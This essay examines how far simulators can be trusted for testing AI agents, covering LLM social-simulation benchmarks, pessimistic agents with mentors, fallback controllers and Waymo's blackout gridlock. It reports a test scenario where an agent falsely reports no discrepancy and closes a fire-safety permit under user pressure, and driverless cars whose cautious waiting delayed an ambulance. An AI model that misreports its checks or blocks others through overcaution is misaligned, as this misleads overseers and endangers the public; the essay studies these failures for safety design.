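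*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how well language models reproduce the results of 30 classic social experiments. Each experiment compares groups that differ in one factor, such as the size of a penalty. The researchers first asked eight models which way the factor would change the result. They then had each model play all the participants and observed the result. The score was the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the opposite direction, so 1 is perfect and 0 means right and reversed results were equally common.

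The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 when it predicted the results directly but 0.453 when it simulated the participants. Its simulations showed an effect in the right direction 66 per cent of the time, an effect in the opposite direction 21 per cent of the time, and no effect the rest of the time. On experiments about networks and communication, the eight models averaged 0.011, so they were wrong about the direction almost as often as they were right. GLM-5.3's score ranged from 0.220 to 0.593 depending on the wording of the instruction to play a participant.

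Zheng and colleagues give a simple example of how a simulation can model each individual accurately but the group inaccurately. Two people each choose 0 or 1 at random, then choose again. The first person always repeats their choice. The second does the same if they cannot see the first person's choice, so the two match half the time. Suppose that when the second person can see that choice, real people copy it and simulated people choose the opposite. Each person still chooses 0 and 1 equally often, but real pairs now always match, while simulated pairs never do.

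The models also did worse when more steps separated the factor from the result, which is a bad sign for simulating effects that take years. All 30 experiments had published results, so they did not test how the models handle unprecedented events, but the models' frequent failure to reproduce known results gives little reason to trust them with such events.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) came closer to testing unfamiliar situations by changing the rules of well-known games. In the ultimatum game, one player offers the other a share of 100 points. Normally, both get nothing if the second player refuses. In the altered version, the second player got 40 points for refusing, so it made sense to refuse any smaller offer. Only one of the 12 models, the only one trained to reason, reliably switched from refusing to accepting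 at 40 points. Another, Qwen3-8B, accepted even offers of 10. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and stronger ones may do better. But a simulator of a society would need to get this right, because its users often want to predict how people will behave after the rules change.

The most encouraging evidence comes from surveys. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated with the real ones at 0.85. Accuracy remained high for experiments that were unpublished when the model's training data ended, so memory cannot explain the whole result. However, Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology notes that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. The participants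 also answered separately, so the test did not cover how people react to one another.

*AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes an experiment on an event without a close precedent in recent American life. Kozlowski and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 whose training data ended in October 2019, before the COVID-19 pandemic. The model reproduced the differences between political parties' supporters over pandemic policy in 84 per cent of cases. A simulator can therefore be informative about a new event once someone has described it. But the researchers, not the model, introduced the pandemic, and predicting who will support a policy is much easier than predicting what the policy will do.

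### Gross errors in a partial simulator

People who favour partial simulators argue that many serious mistakes are obvious long before they do harm. In one of Jia and colleagues' scenarios, an agent handled the paperwork for a building permit. According to a summary, the building had passed every inspection, but the original records showed that it still needed another fire-safety inspection. The agent looked up those records, wrongly reported no discrepancy, and closed the permit when the simulated user pressed it to hurry.

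The harm test could stop at the closing of the permit, which a clerk would know was a mistake. The simulator therefore did not have to include a fire, the people in the building or the months before anything went wrong. Even short runs can expose such errors. In 55 per cent of the 170 unsafe runs the researchers analysed, the first unsafe step came within the agent's first two turns. The designers of the bill-paying agent could likewise test whether it pays an invoice for goods that nobody ordered, without simulating a criminal as inventive as a real one.

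Designers can also choose a part of the domain where they can check the simulator. *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a project with emergency planners at a university. The researchers first simulated 100 students exchanging messages during a lockdown. The planners agreed that misinformation was important but objected that nobody could compare its simulated spread with real behaviour. Together they switched to simulating an evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, where they could watch how real crowds moved. By the fifth and final round of development, the simulations had informed procedures that the university adopted.

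## What protects against dangers the simulator left out?

Few people who favour simulating first would rely on simulation alone. Their main reply to the problem of omissions is that a simulator is only a first filter, and that an agent should still act cautiously in the real world. But caution learned in the simulator covers only the dangers the simulator contained, so protection against omitted dangers, such as the vapour from a punctured can, has to come from somewhere else.

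### An agent that assumes the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent to avoid kinds of failure that its designers cannot specify. The agent is a mathematical ideal, not a working program. It starts with a large collection of world models and gives each a weight, its probability of being the true one. After every observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted well gain weight. It then takes the models in order, heaviest first, until their total weight exceeds a fixed level β. For each possible policy, it finds the lowest expected reward that any of these models predicts, and it prefers the policy with the highest minimum.

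Suppose the warehouse robot has only two models. In the first, which has a weight of 0.96, a hard grip is harmless and worth 0.9, while a gentle grip is worth 0.8. In the second, which has a weight of 0.04, a hard grip ends all future reward and is worth 0, while a gentle grip is still worth 0.8. An ordinary agent averages over the models, values the hard grip at 0.864 and grips hard. With β at 0.95, the pessimistic agent also grips hard, because the first model's weight alone exceeds β. With β at 0.99, it must also consider the second model, where a hard grip is worth 0, so it grips gently.

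Such an agent might do very little, so it also has a mentor, a person or program known to be safe, who can choose actions for it. At each step, the agent randomly draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's policy, according to their weights, and uses them to calculate how much reward the mentor would earn. The agent lets the mentor choose the action if this reward exceeds its own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case estimate is zero.

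Cohen and Hutter proved that, for any event that has never happened before, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it, however long it runs, if β is close enough to 1. The designers do not have to define the event or know that it is bad.

The proof uses an imaginary "doom model" that matches the true world until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can therefore count against the doom model more than against the true one, so if β is high enough, the doom model stays among those the agent considers. In that model, causing the event is worth nothing, so the agent either does something else or asks the mentor.

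The chance that the agent breaks a precedent is at most

(1 − β)/w,

where w is the doom model's weight at the start. If w is one in a million and the designers will accept a 1 per cent chance, they need a β of 0.99999999. The agent then has to consider enough models to cover all but one part in 100 million of its beliefs.

This protection has drawbacks. Cohen and Hutter have no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. They proved that it eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor and asks for help less and less often, but not how long either takes. They argue informally that it should do better than a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that the evidence makes 99 per cent certain. They also cite experiments by Gaskett in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. The theorem behind the protection applies to good events as well as bad ones,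 so a robot pessimistic enough never to puncture the first can may also never try the first shortcut unless the mentor takes it first.

The guarantee also requires a mentor who will not cause the catastrophe and a collection of models that includes the true world. If the designers filled the collection with variants of their warehouse simulator, none would contain air, and the theorem would not apply. They could avoid this by including every model a computer could run, but then nobody could carry out the calculation.

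Simulated practice can remove the protection too. The theorem defines an event by what the agent has observed and done. If the mentor has always gripped gently, a hard grip is unprecedented, and a sufficiently pessimistic robot will avoid it even though nobody has considered what a hard grip could do to an aerosol can. But if the robot first grips hard ten million times in a simulator and treats that experience as real, hard grips have a precedent, and the simulated runs seem to refute the model in which hard grips end in disaster.

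### Why an agent cannot safely try everything

A pessimistic agent never learns what it would have gained from the things it refuses to try. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied the opposite ideal, an agent guaranteed to eventually act as well as possible from wherever it finds itself, in any world that a computer could simulate. They proved that, for any event, either the event will happen or the agent will lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in their word, incapacitated.

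To see why, suppose the agent gives up hard grips after the fiftieth. One possible world is identical to the real one until the fifty-first hard grip, after which it gives the highest reward forever. An agent in that world would see the same things the real agent sees, so it would also stop at 50 and miss the reward. That contradicts the guarantee, which covers every possible world. The agent can therefore never permanently give up anything it can still try. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the chance of avoiding one is 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005 per cent after 10,000.

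The proof assumes that the real world offers no way to earn nearly the highest reward forever, since an agent that had found one could stop exploring. The result gives no timescale, and a designer can avoid it by demanding less of the agent. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it.

Simulating first does not get around the result, because a fifty-first grip in a simulator cannot rule out that the fifty-first real grip would turn out differently. If the designers have the agent accept the simulated answer and skip the real attempt, the agent is no longer certain to find the best policy, and it is exposed to whatever the simulator omits.

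Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and asks most often when it expects to learn most. They point out that a mentor who only watches and vetoes may fail to recognise the danger when an agent begins a complicated series of actions, even if the mentor would never perform those actions, simply because they are unfamiliar. Letting the mentor act can therefore protect against a danger the mentor doesn't know about, whereas blind-spot detection needs an overseer who can tell that an action is unacceptable.

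Losing the ability to cause an event can be a good thing. An engineer can prevent the accident by fitting the warehouse robot with a gripper too weak to puncture a can.

### Fallback controllers and absolute prohibitions

Engineers can also leave an agent's abilities unrestricted and take control away when it nears danger. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2024) applies an established safety design called Simplex to an agent that trains in a simulator and keeps learning in a real machine. A second, simpler controller runs alongside the agent as a fallback. It only has to keep the machine safe, and engineers can verify its behaviour from a physical model.

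A coordinator combines measurements of the machine's state into a single score. A score above 1 means the machine has left its safe region. When the score reaches a threshold somewhat below 1, the coordinator gives control to the fallback for a set time, long enough to bring the machine well back inside the region. Both controllers run continuously, so the switch causes no delay. The fallback's safe actions also replace the agent's unsafe ones in the training data, so the agent learns from the correction. Cao and colleagues tested the design on a cart that balances a pole and on a real four-legged robot.

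The coordinator and fallback are meant to cope with unknown unknowns, and in one respect they can. If a worn wheel or spilled oil pushes a robot towards its limit, the coordinator reacts to the measurements, whatever the cause. But the designers have to set the limits in advance, for quantities that the sensors measure, and a limit on speed or tilt would not detect an irritant vapour. The fallback's own model can also be wrong. If the warehouse floor is much more slippery than the model allows for, the fallback will start braking too late.

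Barrington proposes absolute prohibitions. An agent would first compare its options by how well they respect its duties and consider other benefits only to break ties, so no number of fast deliveries could make up for an injury. He argues that this would block some harmful behaviour that an agent had learned from a gap in its simulator. It would also interfere little with learning, because the forbidden acts are almost never the best ones. But the prohibitions must be worded carefully, because an AI that may not kill people might instead make their lives so miserable that they kill themselves.

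Whether a prohibition covers an unforeseen danger depends on what it forbids. A ban on injuring people won't stop the robot from crushing an aerosol can and releasing the vapour if it has learned that hard grips injure nobody. A limit on how hard it may squeeze any parcel works whatever is inside. The designers can set that limit without knowing about aerosol cans, but they need some reason to limit force in particular.

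Nearly every act carries some risk of harm, so an agent that could take no risk at all could do almost nothing. Barrington proposes rounding the expected violation of a duty, so that very small risks count as zero. Suppose a warehouse robot rounds to the nearest thousandth of an injury. If one hard grip in a million releases gas and each release injures 24 people, a single grip causes 0.000024 injuries on average, which rounds to zero. But a hundred robots that each make 500 such grips a day would injure 1.2 people a day on average. Barrington suggests rounding more finely once an agent has already taken some risks. Each robot would then have to keep count of its hard grips, because a day's worth causes 0.012 injuries on average, 12 times the unit it rounds to.

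### Gradual release

A company can limit the harm from any cause, including one that nobody has recognised, by exposing fewer people to its system at first. Waymo had allowed its driverless taxis onto freeways in only five of its 13 US operating areas when it paused all freeway driving in November 2026, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026). The pause followed a ban in California, which CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* attributes to cars driving through construction zones. Restricting freeway driving to five areas had limited exposure before anyone knew of a particular problem. The pause, like the restrictions after the San Antonio flood, required people to notice the incidents and understand what they had in common.

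A small release will probably miss a rare danger, just as a small sample of test runs would. Other dangers arise only once a system is large, so a small release can't reveal them however long it lasts.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the company introduced these checks in its early days "out of an abundance of caution", and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

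In a January filing to state regulators, Waymo (2026) reported no notable trouble at dark traffic signals in the first hours. But at about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above normal and the answers slowed. Some cars waited at dark intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

Such a queue can build up quickly. Suppose 100 cars share ten remote workers, who each need half a minute per request and so can answer 20 requests a minute between them. If each car asks for help once in every ten minutes of driving, about ten requests arrive each minute and nobody waits long. During a blackout, each car might ask after every two minutes of driving, so 50 requests would arrive each minute with all 100 cars moving. The queue would grow until only 40 cars were moving, because 40 cars send just the 20 requests a minute that the workers can handle. The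 other 60 would be stopped, and each stop would last about three minutes instead of half a minute.

Waiting for help is sensible for one car, and a simulator with one car and a helper who always answers promptly would show only a short, safe pause. In San Francisco, the cars needed help at the same time because they had all met the same condition. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's Chinmay Jain told a city hearing that the system's "cautious approach" to dark signals and the scale of the blackout had both contributed, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

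It is harder to say how much of the gridlock the cars caused. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that other drivers and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In one, a stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency concedes that it is difficult to separate the cars' effects from those of the power cut, but it also thinks busy staff left many incidents unrecorded.

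The backlog also affected how stopped cars were cleared. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on 31 calls to Waymo's hotline, including one that lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at the March 2026 hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed its answers on the hotline. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that the company had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, or one for every 43.

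Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so its staff can step in earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so the cars have an explanation for the dark signals and send fewer requests. KQED adds that the company improved its staffing for major incidents, although it would not say by how much. Both technical changes are aimed at dark traffic signals and would be of little use in an emergency that cut the cars off from their remote helpers altogether.

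Waymo cars blocked streets again on 4 July 2026, when heavy traffic after a fireworks display stranded dozens of them in the city's Presidio district. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). A map of blackouts would not have prevented this, because the trouble began with a crowd leaving an event.

A rule about results can cover causes that nobody has listed. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the state will penalise companies whose driverless cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, whatever the reason. The penalty comes only after the delay, but it gives companies a reason to keep spare staff and tow trucks for emergencies they can't predict. SFMTA has also asked the state to require companies to have emergency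 plans that scale with fleet size and to test them with city agencies in tabletop or road exercises.

Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and his co-authors propose requiring companies to take part in simulations of their response to different emergencies, according to Smart Cities Dive. The simulations would have to include the remote workers and the telephone lines as well as the cars. The organisers would still have to choose the emergency, but they would not have to predict what would go wrong in it. If they had chosen a citywide blackout and used realistic numbers of cars and staff, they could have watched the queue form.
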